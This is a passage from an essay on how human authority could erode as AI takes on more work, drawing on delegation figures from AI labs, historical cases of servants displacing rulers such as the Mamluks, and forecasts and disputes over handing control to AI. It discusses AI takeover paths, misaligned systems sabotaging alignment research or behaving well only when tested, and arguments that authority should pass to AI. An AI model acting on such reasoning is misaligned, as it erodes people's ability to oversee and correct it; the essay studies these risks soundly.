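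He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thinks it unlikely. AI has to be truthful where users can check its answers, and he thinks this honesty might carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep a truthful model for their own use. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because fairly well-aligned systems could do a great deal of research on improving alignment. Systems that sabotaged this research would be the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. But he allows that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent, and then even a great deal of research might not be enough.

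Another reply was that leaders often appoint bad advisers even when good ones are available. This seems the strongest objection to Davidson's argument, because it applies even if the technical problem is solved. A leader who dismisses people for bringing unwelcome news could also switch to a more agreeable AI. Davidson answered that AI advisers would be more likely to fail to warn of a loss of influence than of a threat to everyone's lives. That answer still allows for relative disempowerment.

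### How much people delegate today

Delegation is easiest to see at AI companies because they have the most capable systems and publish figures on how they use them. In June 2026, Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September it was writing over 90%, and in the third quarter each engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to a company filing covered by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). An engineer who read all of her new code in 2024 and reads the same number of lines today would now read about 2% of it. Another AI can review the rest, but she then depends on that AI's report.

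Research is moving in the same direction. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's work on developing its models, up from none in February (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). "Led" means that it completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude was involved in some way in about 90% of the work, and around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering, which is the overload problem on a very large scale.

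OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents finish research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that humans are still central to AI development. The figures support this for now, though the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

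People still make most of the larger decisions in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise got Claude to do more work per instruction. So the people best able to check the work also delegate the most at a time, although the study's figures don't show how carefully they check it.

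This division of labour gives people less control than it seems to. Frederick the Great decided what to do about serfdom, and his officials decided how to do it. Claude is also getting better at the larger decisions. In an internal experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with human researchers' choices at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the researchers' judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

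Delegation extends beyond programmers and minor tasks. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study in which independent groups, including researchers at Stanford and Oxford, examined roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. In more than half, people delegated tasks with significant consequences, which suggests that they do not keep all important decisions for themselves.

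None of these figures measures real authority directly. A company could let AI write all its code and still make every important decision itself, or use AI for very little code but follow its advice on strategy without question. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, then correcting for the proposals subordinates don't make because they expect the boss to reject them. An owner would rarely overrule an AI that had learned her preferences, even if she was paying close attention. They also suggest finding out whom people try to win over. If suppliers start designing their offers to appeal to a company's purchasing AI instead of its purchasing manager, the AI probably makes the decisions.

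Counting human approvals does not settle who is deciding either, since people may approve an AI's work without really examining it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, and warns that the person may then take the blame for results they couldn't control. The research it reviews found that giving people the AI's explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

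An independent source of information might help more, as it helped Weber's constitutional king. Huamani reports that Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work within the company and monitor its safety efforts. The evaluators' value will depend partly on how much they can find out without relying on Claude.

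## What became of rulers whose abler servants governed for them?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can keep the right to overrule her agent and still decide almost nothing, but the model doesn't cover how long she then keeps that right. Several dynasties spent generations in this position, reigning while soldiers or ministers governed in their name. From their histories we can roughly measure how long it took abler servants to take over the decisions once a ruler had come to depend on them, and how long after that the ruler lost the throne. The servants were abler at war or administration, but nothing suggests that they were more intelligent than their masters.

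### How the Ayyubids bought an army

Some writers on AI see a precedent in the Mamluks of Egypt, slave soldiers who overthrew the dynasty that had bought and trained them. *Mamluk* means "one owned" in Arabic. By the ninth century, the caliphs of Baghdad had made slave soldiers an important part of their army. Petry explains in *The Mamluk Sultanate* that the caliphs expected a foreigner with no local ties to be loyal because he owed his whole position to his owner.

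Middle East Forum's *Military Slaves*, a summary of a book by the historian Daniel Pipes, describes how military slaves were usually trained. Buyers looked for boys from outside the Muslim world, preferably about 12 years old, who already had some of their own people's fighting skills but were young enough to change. The boys converted to Islam and spent five to eight years on military exercises and religious instruction. They then became full-time soldiers, and the best rose to high office. Qalawun, a future sultan, was known as "al-Alfi", from the Arabic for "thousand", because he had cost 1,000 dinars.

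This training made the soldiers loyal to their master and to one another, which could cause trouble when the master died. Keeping them apart from the local population was supposed to prevent divided loyalties. According to Petry, it also led them to see themselves as a privileged caste, entitled to a large share of public money in return for protecting the state.

Al-Salih Ayyub belonged to the Ayyubid dynasty, which Saladin had founded. In 1230, while he was heir to the Egyptian throne, he bought many slave soldiers, 1,000 by one account. His father suspected him of planning to seize the country and removed him from the succession. Some years later he lost Damascus, and most of his slave soldiers deserted him. He kept buying slave soldiers after he became sultan of Egypt in 1240, apparently because he trusted his relatives and their officers even less. He imprisoned officers who had served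 his father and brother, and gave their land grants to his own men. By 1241 most of his commanders were his former slaves. His best-known regiment was the Bahriyya.

### The killing of Turanshah

Sultan al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading the Nile Delta. Lev (2023), in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah and the Political Legacy of Sultan al-Ṣāliḥ*, uses the chronicles to reconstruct what happened next. The sultan's widow, Shajar al-Durr, and a eunuch in charge of his slave soldiers kept the death secret and sent for his exiled son, Turanshah. The inner circle thus followed hereditary succession at first. Turanshah reached the army in February 1250 and announced that he wanted to replace the people who had run his father's government. On 3 May his father's slave soldiers killed him.

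The officers did not abolish the dynasty at once. Shajar al-Durr, a former slave, reigned for about three months and then had to marry the army's commander, Aybak, who took a royal title. But Ayyubid princes still ruled in Syria and had a much better claim to Egypt than a former slave, so the officers made a six-year-old Ayyubid boy, al-Ashraf Musa, the nominal sultan. For some time both his name and Aybak's appeared on official documents. In about 1254 Aybak removed and imprisoned the boy and ruled alone.

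Real authority thus passed to the soldiers about ten years after al-Salih filled his officer corps with them, and the dynasty kept its title in Egypt for another four. Middle East Forum assumes a longer interval, at least 30 years, between the start of a system of military slavery and the slaves' rise to power, because a boy of 15 would reach prominence at about 45. That interval fits the Ayyubids only if we count from al-Salih's father, who was already giving confiscated land to his own slave soldiers in 1221.

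### Were the Mamluks really like a misaligned AI?

Lev gives reasons to doubt most of the version of the Mamluks' rise that appeals to people who worry about AI. In that version, the soldiers begin as perfectly obedient servants, quietly gather power, save the country from the crusaders and then act together to overthrow their masters. But al-Salih's soldiers had not been reliably obedient, since most had abandoned him before he became sultan. The story that the Bahriyya won the decisive battle against the French depends on one chronicler, Ibn Wasil, who wanted to present the Mamluks as al-Salih's true heirs. Most soldiers in the Ayyubid armies were born free.

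The Mamluks were not united either. In January 1254 Aybak had one of their leaders killed, and most of the Bahriyya fled to Syria, where they served a series of princes and fought against their former comrades in Egypt. Aybak's wife had him murdered in 1257. His former slave Qutuz deposed Aybak's son in 1259 and defeated the Mongols in 1260. A few weeks later Baybars, a member of the Bahriyya, led a plot to kill Qutuz, and then succeeded him.

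Lev concludes that the Bahriyya mattered mainly as a source of officers. Other historians rate them more highly as soldiers, and the chronicles contain too little about the regiment's size and organisation to settle the question. If Lev is right, the takeover needed no long-term plan. The former slaves already held the key commands when the throne fell vacant, and the new sultan threatened to dismiss them. People who look only for a coordinated conspiracy among AI systems could miss this kind of danger.

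The Ayyubids in Syria couldn't exploit the Mamluks' divisions, because they depended on slave soldiers too. When the ruler of Damascus invaded Egypt soon after the coup, one of his slave regiments changed sides during the battle and helped Aybak win.

### How the Mamluks replaced themselves

Once in power, the Mamluks controlled the purchase and training of new slave soldiers. The historian Ibn Khaldun, in a passage Petry quotes, admired how successive intakes kept the state young. The system lasted 267 years, until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517.

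Two rules were meant to keep the Mamluks from becoming a hereditary class, but neither held completely. Their sons were born free and Muslim, so they couldn't become slave soldiers, and an officer held his land only in return for service. Yet Qalawun took the throne in 1279, and his descendants held it for most of the next century. Levanoni (2009), in *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate*, finds that the Mamluks were never clear about how the succession should work. Blaydes (2018), in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, shows that land gradually moved from revocable grants into religious endowments and more private kinds of ownership. Endowments let officers provide for their children, so the state lost much of its hold over the officers.

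The Mamluks, who had taken power from the Ayyubids, also overthrew their own sultans. In 1341 a senior officer, Qawsun, put a boy of about seven on the throne and governed for him. Other Mamluks overthrew them both within six months. Beaumont (2004), in *Political Violence and Ideology in Mamluk Society*, quotes an earlier historian's remark that most of the sultans died violently at the hands of rival officers. Taking over from the Ayyubids gave the Mamluks lasting control as a group, but it made the top position very dangerous.

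The Ayyubids lost Egypt completely to the Mamluks, while ordinary Egyptians had mixed fortunes after 1250. The Mamluks stopped the Mongols and made Cairo rich, so some have suggested that Egypt was lucky to lose its old rulers. Ibn Khaldun credited the Mamluks with saving Islam, though he revised his history while serving them as a judge. But the Mamluk sultan Aybak terrorised his subjects to make a new tax easier to collect, and heavy taxes and confiscations were common under both dynasties.

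### Other reigning families

The table compares the Ayyubids with five other families. The starting dates for dependence are approximate, and moving one by a generation would greatly change the first interval.

| Rulers | Who governed for them | From dependence to loss of real authority | From there to loss of title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyubid sultans of Egypt | Slave soldiers | 1240–1250 (10 years) | 1250–1254 (4 years) |
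| Ikhshidid rulers of Egypt | Kafur, a slave with military experience | Unclear | 946–966 (20 years) |
| Merovingian kings of the Franks | Mayors of the palace | 639–687 (48 years) | 687–751 (64 years) |
| Kings of Nepal | Rana prime ministers | 1806–1846 (40 years) | 1846–2008 (162 years), regaining power in 1951 |
| Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad | Slave soldiers, then Buyid emirs | 833–945 (112 years), with a recovery | 945–1258 (313 years), with a recovery |
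| Emperors of Japan | Shoguns | 1156–1185 (29 years) | Still on the throne after 841 years |

The mayor of the palace was originally the head of the Frankish king's household. After Dagobert I died in 639 and left two young sons, mayors governed for a series of child kings. One of them, Pippin II, defeated his main rivals in 687, and his grandson Pippin the Short deposed the last Merovingian king in 751. The picture of these kings as helpless figures in ox-carts comes from Einhard, a courtier of the family that replaced them. Surviving court judgments from around 700 show King Childebert III ruling against Pippin II's own sons, so the kings may have kept real authority after 687.

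Caliph al-Mutasim, who came to power in 833, relied heavily on Turkish slave soldiers. In 861 the Turkish guards killed one of his successors, and over the next decade they installed and removed several caliphs. Later caliphs regained control for a generation or so, but in 936 one of them handed the government to a general. The Buyids, who took Baghdad in 945, were outsiders from northern Iran rather than the caliph's servants, but servants had already taken much of the caliph's power by then. The Buyids kept control until the Seljuk Turks replaced them in 1055.

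By the mid-1100s, regents and retired emperors had governed for Japan's reigning emperors for much of the previous three centuries. In 1156, rival factions at court called in warriors to settle a succession dispute. By 1185 one warrior, Minamoto no Yoritomo, had won a civil war and obtained the right to appoint officials across the country, and in 1192 he became shogun, or military ruler. After he died, his widow's family, the Hojo, began governing for the shoguns, who became figureheads appointed by figurehead emperors.

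Nepal had a powerful chief minister from 1806, when its king was a child. In 1846 an army officer, Jung Bahadur, came to power after a massacre of leading nobles at the palace. His family took the name Rana and made the office of prime minister hereditary.

In most of these cases, real authority passed to the servants within about 50 years. How long the rulers kept their titles varied much more, and seems to have depended on how easily the servants could find a substitute for the title. Any successful commander could call himself a sultan. A caliph was supposed to come from the Prophet's tribe, which the Buyids could not join, and Japan's emperors claimed descent from the sun goddess. Six cases can't prove this, but the pattern suggests that laws that stop AIs from holding property or office might preserve human titles for a very long time without keeping people in control.

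### Why usurpers keep a figurehead

A figurehead makes it easier to get people to obey. Officials, judges and taxpayers who would resist a usurper's orders may follow the same orders when they come in the king's name. The Buyids were Shia Muslims and did not accept the Abbasids' religious claims, yet they kept a Sunni caliph, who gave them titles that their Sunni subjects respected. The ideal figurehead has authority with the public but not with the usurper's own troops. According to a later chronicler, the first Buyid ruler of Baghdad considered installing a Shia caliph instead, but an adviser warned him that his soldiers would obey a caliph they believed in, even if that caliph ordered them to kill him.

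Rivals may also prefer a weak king to one of themselves. In about 656 a Frankish mayor, Grimoald, put his own son on the throne, and hostile nobles soon captured Grimoald and had him killed. His relatives waited almost a century before trying again. Aybak's first reign in 1250 lasted five days before the other officers insisted that the Ayyubid boy be made sultan alongside him. Each of them could keep hoping for power as long as Aybak did not hold the throne alone.

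Keeping a king costs a usurper little compared with deposing him. For example, keeping him might cost 1% of the state's revenue each year, while deposing him might add 5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a revolt that would cost half a year's revenue. Deposing him would then have an expected cost of 2.5% of revenue a year, so the usurper would do better to keep him. If the added risk fell below 2 percentage points, deposing him would be cheaper. A figurehead can therefore be safe for generations and then lose his position quickly once people stop caring about the title.

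### How these arrangements ended

The Merovingians kept their throne until Pippin the Short, the mayor of the palace who governed for them, found another source of legitimacy. By 751 his family had no serious rival for the post of mayor. He sent envoys to ask Pope Zachary whether it was right that the Frankish kings had no power, and the pope reportedly answered that the man with the power should be king. Pippin had the last Merovingian king shorn of his long hair, a mark of royalty, and sent to a monastery.

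The Abbasid caliphs regained much of Iraq in the twelfth century as the Seljuks weakened, but an outside power, the Mongols, ended their rule in Baghdad in 1258 by taking the city and killing the caliph. The Mamluks found a surviving relative useful, and from 1261 they kept a line of Abbasid caliphs in Cairo who had almost no power.

A figurehead is also dangerous to keep, since opponents can act in his name. Emperor Go-Daigo helped bring down Japan's first shogunate in 1333, but the general who had made this possible drove him out three years later and founded another. In 1868 samurai from the western domains of Satsuma and Choshu overthrew the last shogunate and announced that the emperor ruled again. He was 15, and they made most of the decisions. The emperor's title had stayed useful for nearly seven centuries, but mostly to the people who acted in his name.

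Nepal is the clearest case of a figurehead recovering real power. In November 1950 King Tribhuvan escaped to the Indian embassy with most of his family. The Ranas crowned a three-year-old grandson he had left behind, but India refused to recognise the child, and armed opponents of the Ranas attacked from across the border. Some Ranas had also turned against their relatives. In February 1951 the king returned and proclaimed the end of their 105-year rule. His son dismissed an elected government in 1960 and ruled directly. The recovery depended on India, which the Ranas did not control and which still treated the king as the lawful ruler.

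### The servants who did not take over

People remember these families because their servants took over. A minister who governs well for 20 years and dies in office makes a much less dramatic story. Cardinal Mazarin ran France for the young Louis XIV. When Mazarin died in 1661, Louis announced that he would govern without a chief minister. Ottoman grand viziers ran an empire, but the sultan could still have one of them, Kara Mustafa, strangled in 1683 after he failed to take Vienna.

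Slave soldiers were often loyal too. During the civil war of 811 to 819, according to History Today's *Masters and Mamluks*, a commander whose army had fled urged his slaves to save themselves. Instead, they disabled their own horses so that they couldn't escape, and attacked.

Middle East Forum's list of 17 major Muslim dynasties allows a rough correction for this bias. Sixteen of them used slave soldiers, but the list's short descriptions mention only one established dynasty, the Ayyubids, losing its throne to them outright. Slaves also dominated the Abbasid government for a time and almost took control of the Seljuk one. The true risk was probably higher than one in 16, because the list contains the largest, longest-lasting and most influential dynasties, and a dynasty that its slaves overthrew early was unlikely to be included.

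A broader comparison suggests that relying on slave soldiers still endangered the ruler. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs reigned in western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but European kings later came to reign much longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how rulers raised armies. European kings needed local lords to supply soldiers, so they had to bargain with the lords and accept limits on royal power. A sultan who imported slave soldiers could ignore local notables, who therefore never became strong enough to restrain him or to give his rule a stable basis.

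This is evidence of an association, and other differences between the regions could explain part of it. For example, European kingdoms increasingly passed the crown to the eldest son, which left fewer brothers with a reason to fight. Many medieval historians also doubt that "feudalism" describes a single system. Reign length measures how safe a ruler was, not how long his regime survived. The Mamluk state lasted a long time despite its rulers' short reigns.

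If Blaydes and Chaney are right, the sultans weakened everyone else who had a stake in their survival by relying on servants with no local ties. The mistake was easy to make, because such servants seemed safer than lords who could refuse an order. A government or company that replaces awkward employees with compliant AI may be making the same mistake.

### What an AI would have that a Mamluk did not

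A Mamluk took years to train, grew old and had rivals among his comrades. Mazarin's death gave Louis XIV the chance to govern for himself. The owner of an AI system might never get such a chance, because the system can run indefinitely or be replaced with a similar one. Copies of one system might also avoid the feuds that killed Aybak and Qutuz. A single system might also write its owner's letters, keep his accounts and summarise his enemies' intentions, which al-Salih's soldiers did not do.

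The Mamluks had some advantages that AI currently lacks. They carried the state's weapons, held land and could legally become sultans once freed. Their owners couldn't copy them or restore an earlier version, and al-Salih had no way to test how his Mamluks would behave after his death. An AI developer can at least try to run such tests repeatedly, although a system that recognised a test might behave well only during it.

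The Mamluks also needed the people they ruled. Aybak relied on a civilian vizier to run the administration, and the vizier employed a deputy valued for his loyalty and his ability to speak Turkish with the officers. Peasants grew the food and paid the taxes that supported the army. An AI that could do the work of the vizier, his deputy and the peasants would not need them.

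## How long might human authority last once AI is more capable?

Most of the dynasties that depended on more capable servants lost real authority within about 50 years, and Britain's landowners kept their veto in Parliament for most of a century after industry overtook farming. These intervals come from economies that took a generation or more to double in size. If AI makes economies grow much faster, some changes that took a century could take a few years. But a four-year term of office would still last four years, so the three losses may not speed up together.

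### Growth and the calendar

Suppose newcomers need three doublings of the economy to displace an elite. That number is realistic, since Britain's economy doubled about two and a half times between the 1820s and 1911, when the House of Lords lost its veto. At 2% annual growth, roughly Britain's rate in the nineteenth century, output doubles about every 35 years, so the elite would keep power for about 105 years. If output doubled every two years, the elite would keep power for only six. That would require growth of about 41% a year, which no large economy has ever sustained.

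This calculation assumes that everything keeps pace with growth. Economic share probably does, roughly, because newcomers get much of their wealth from new investment. But formal titles mostly change hands on calendar time, however fast the economy grows. American representatives serve for two years, presidents for four and senators for six, and federal judges can stay for life. Americans would elect a president about 26 times in 105 years, but only once or twice in six.

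To allow for this, suppose that newcomers need *n* doublings to overtake an elite economically, and then *L* years of elections, lawsuits and legislation to remove its legal powers. If each doubling takes *D* years, the number of years the elite lasts is

*nD* + *L*

| What it takes to displace the elite | Output doubles every 35 years | Every 10 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three doublings, no legal delay | 105 years | 30 years | 6 years |
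| Two doublings, then 35 years of legal change | 105 years | 55 years | 39 years |
| One doubling, then 70 years of legal change | 105 years | 80 years | 72 years |

All three elites last 105 years in the slow economy, so that figure alone can't distinguish them. In the fastest economy, they last between 6 and 72 years. Even a perfect record of how long past elites survived would therefore leave a wide range of estimates for how long human authority might last once AI is more capable, unless we also knew how much of the delay was due to law.

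A slow legal process also delays laws that would protect people. Suppose a government needs ten years to design a tax on AI wealth, pass it and defend it in court, and people lose 10% of their remaining share of the economy each time output doubles. When the tax begins, they still have 97% of their original share if output doubles every 35 years, but 59% if it doubles every two years. *Position* argues that once a state lives mainly on taxes from AI, it has less incentive to look after its citizens, so legislators need to pass such taxes before then.

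Laws can change quickly when enough people want them to. The fight over the House of Lords' veto took two years, and the British Parliament passed its emergency coronavirus law in less than a week in March 2020. Most of the delay in changing a law comes from getting people to agree, and money can shorten it. If AI-run firms become very rich, laws that favour AI might pass quickly while laws that protect people still take a long time.

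Real authority depends much less on either growth or the calendar. A company can give an AI system control of its purchasing immediately, without a vote or a court case, so the main limits are how fast AI improves and how willing people are to rely on it. OpenAI's agents, for example, nearly tripled their success rate on longer research tasks in seven months. People lose the ability to take the work back more slowly, because those who know how to do it without AI leave or forget over several years. Even so, real authority could disappear before faster growth shows up in the national accounts.

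### Published expectations

Forecasts of how long people have range from a year to several centuries, mainly because they refer to different losses.

Millidge gives the longest estimate. He expects people's share of the economy to shrink over many decades or even centuries, and their political power on Earth to last longer than their economic power. He assumes that the transition stays peaceful and that AIs have to wait for chips, energy and construction. His longest figures are for space projects that would take centuries to build, such as a system to collect most of the sun's energy, so they are little help in estimating how long a parliament could control the AI in its own ministries.

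Millidge expects political power to last because states have been getting stronger and spending more on welfare. That trend developed while governments needed workers and soldiers, so it may not continue once they don't. He also sees a danger in taxing AIs too heavily. If people confiscated everything independent AIs earned, the AIs would have a clear reason to join forces against them, and he thinks people might lose.

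The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks humans might lose their authority within a few years. In early 2025 he collected several estimates. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, suggested that gradual disempowerment might take 5 to 10 years. The AI safety researcher Davidad expected an irrecoverable loss of control within 1 to 5 years, through economic competition or AI systems that exploit people's psychology. He expected human extinction to take longer, 10 to 20 years, because robotics is difficult. Mowshowitz found this plausible and allowed that the point of no return might already have passed.

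The early part of Davidad's range has passed, and people can still switch off or replace the AI systems they use. That doesn't refute him, because nobody has a reliable way to recognise an irrecoverable loss when it happens. The loss could be a dependence on AI that people would discover only when they tried to end it.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a similar range from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that "in five or 10 or 20 years" nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then keep every office and share, but they would have little idea how to use them.

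| Forecaster | Time from the forecast | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Davidad | 1–5 years | People irrecoverably lose control |
| Todd | 5–10 years | Gradual disempowerment runs its course |
| Harari | 5, 10 or 20 years | People stop understanding the systems that run the world |
| Davidad | 10–20 years | Humans become extinct |
| Millidge | Many decades to centuries | People's economic share becomes small, with political power lasting longer |

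David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes the process without giving a date. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that companies will spend some of the profits from replacing workers on changing laws and public opinion. The legal delay *L* in the calculation above would then shrink as the economy grew. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Duvenaud, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, also covers how property rights could erode and why aligning AI with humanity might become unpopular. If he is right about either, legal titles would give people less extra time than the lower rows of the first table suggest.

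Davidson draws almost the opposite conclusion from the slow start. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that a gradual loss of power would let people study the problem as it developed and respond with the help of powerful AI, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might be obvious only when it was too late to resist. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. He therefore suggests leaving much of the work until later. He assumes that AI is at worst mildly misaligned and so wouldn't sabotage the response.

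He also assumes that people will notice in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have ceded their authority. People also have less incentive to respond in relative disempowerment, where most of them are getting richer. Six years would include three US House elections, which is enough to change the law if voters agree about what has gone wrong, but it is probably too short to train a new generation of experts.

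### When does the gap open?

None of these periods can begin before AI is clearly more capable than people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now predicts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on Cortés and Pizarro, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

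The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. The forecast therefore depends heavily on one estimate about one company, although METR's range, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, still implies that progress has sped up.

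These dates mark when human authority would start to be tested, not when it would end. If AI does outdo every expert by the end of 2027, shareholders would still own their shares the next day. The American president would stay in office until January 2029, and the senators elected in November 2026 would serve until January 2033. How much any of them could still decide would depend on what they had delegated to AI by then.

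### What would lengthen or shorten the period

People's most direct control over AI is through chips and electricity. A developer can copy an AI in minutes, but a power station or chip factory takes years to build. As long as people decide who gets computing power, they can limit how many AIs run. Build times also affect the growth calculation, because output can't double every two years if the factories it needs take four years to build. AI would first have to shorten construction or find ways to grow without new plants. But owning shares in a data centre isn't enough to keep this control unless someone loyal to the owners can cut the power and knows when to do it.

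War, shortages or a public revolt against AI could also slow the change. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of gradual change explicitly assumes that only limited resources can disrupt progress.

Competition between firms and states would probably shorten the period of human authority, but Mowshowitz and Davidson disagree about how much, largely because they expect different parties to compete. Davidson has in mind the few dozen leaders of powerful states and AI companies. Mowshowitz argues that every company, government and household that uses AI has to let it act freely or lose to others that do, and that limiting how all of them use AI is much harder than limiting its development. Davidson's small group might agree on how powerful to let AI become and still be unable to stop ordinary firms from handing it their decisions.

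Human oversight rules might not help those firms much either. Mowshowitz questions the use of a human supervisor who doesn't understand the decision and expects to lose her job for slowing things down. He also thinks many people would agree to act as fronts for AI systems, so a rule requiring a human signature could be met without real oversight.

He doesn't think AIs need to coordinate against people for this to happen. He also thinks competition among AIs would protect people no more than checks and balances among humans protect monkeys. Coordination would still greatly affect the timing. Titles survive partly because everyone expects everyone else to respect them, so AIs that agreed to stop respecting them simultaneously could remove most of the legal delay in a day.

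The size of the gap matters too, and people may be able to influence it. Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a difference,

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

where *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so the formula can't give a date. But it does show that people can gain time by improving their controls as well as by slowing AI. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap may still be safe if the controls began with a large margin, and that a gap that stays the same may already be too wide.

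OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart AI becomes and put safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Pauses between increases would give evaluators time to catch up. But the companies would need to trust one another's measurements. An AI might also be only moderately good at mathematics but extremely good at persuasion, which matters more for control of governments.

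Delegation to AI is less dangerous when people can undo it, but undoing it puts a company further behind when its competitors are growing fast. Suppose a company needs five years to retrain its staff and take decisions back from AI, and stops growing meanwhile. Competitors that double in size every 35 years would be about 10% larger by the end, while competitors that double every two years would be nearly six times as large. A company facing the faster competitors would be very reluctant to begin, even if it had noticed that something was wrong.

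Governments and companies can make it easier to take back control by having some staff practise working without AI, or by using systems from several suppliers. An expiry date, like the 30-month limit in Delaware's proposal, also helps because the AI loses its powers unless someone votes to renew them. Slow lawmaking then favours the people who want control back. However, some steps cannot be reversed, and Mowshowitz gives the example of releasing a very capable AI to the public. His fallback plan, which is to ask an aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment, would fail if people had already taken too many such steps.

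### The dispute over handing over control

People could also choose to give up authority sooner. In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should, and an Axios report made the argument widely known. Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, refusing to let it becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that the cars are safer.

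Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the systems think makes sense to reward, perhaps guided by human values. But he expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", and accepts that people may make worse decisions than AI in those cases.

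Rivals objected. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference the same month. Elon Musk, by contrast, repeated his long-held view that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", though he also supports using technology to enhance human brains.

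Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He said the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks. It also reported his warning that self-improving AI may need limits.

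The two sides are closer than they sound, since both say people should stay in charge and both sell systems that do more and more of people's work. Amodei's distinction is useful for formal authority, because an AI can drive a car without having any power to make laws. It is less useful for real authority, which can move to AI through thousands of completed tasks without anyone proposing that AI should govern. Cars are also an imperfect comparison because millions of similar journeys can show whether a car is safe, but a country can't run its economy under AI millions of times to learn whether that is safe.

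Some people in the AI industry expect humans to hand over control to AI, even though they don't want this to happen. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." He urged his lecture audience to reject it, and turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on how people could keep control of their institutions. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who shares this expectation. He told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. He was more afraid that everyone might die.

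The belief that a handover is inevitable could help bring it about. Developers who hold it have less reason to spend money on making delegation reversible, and officials who hold it may not defend their powers. Davidson's strongest argument against his own view includes a similar effect, in which people who are uneasy about AI use it less and start fewer AI companies, so over time they lose influence to people who are comfortable letting AIs pursue their own goals.

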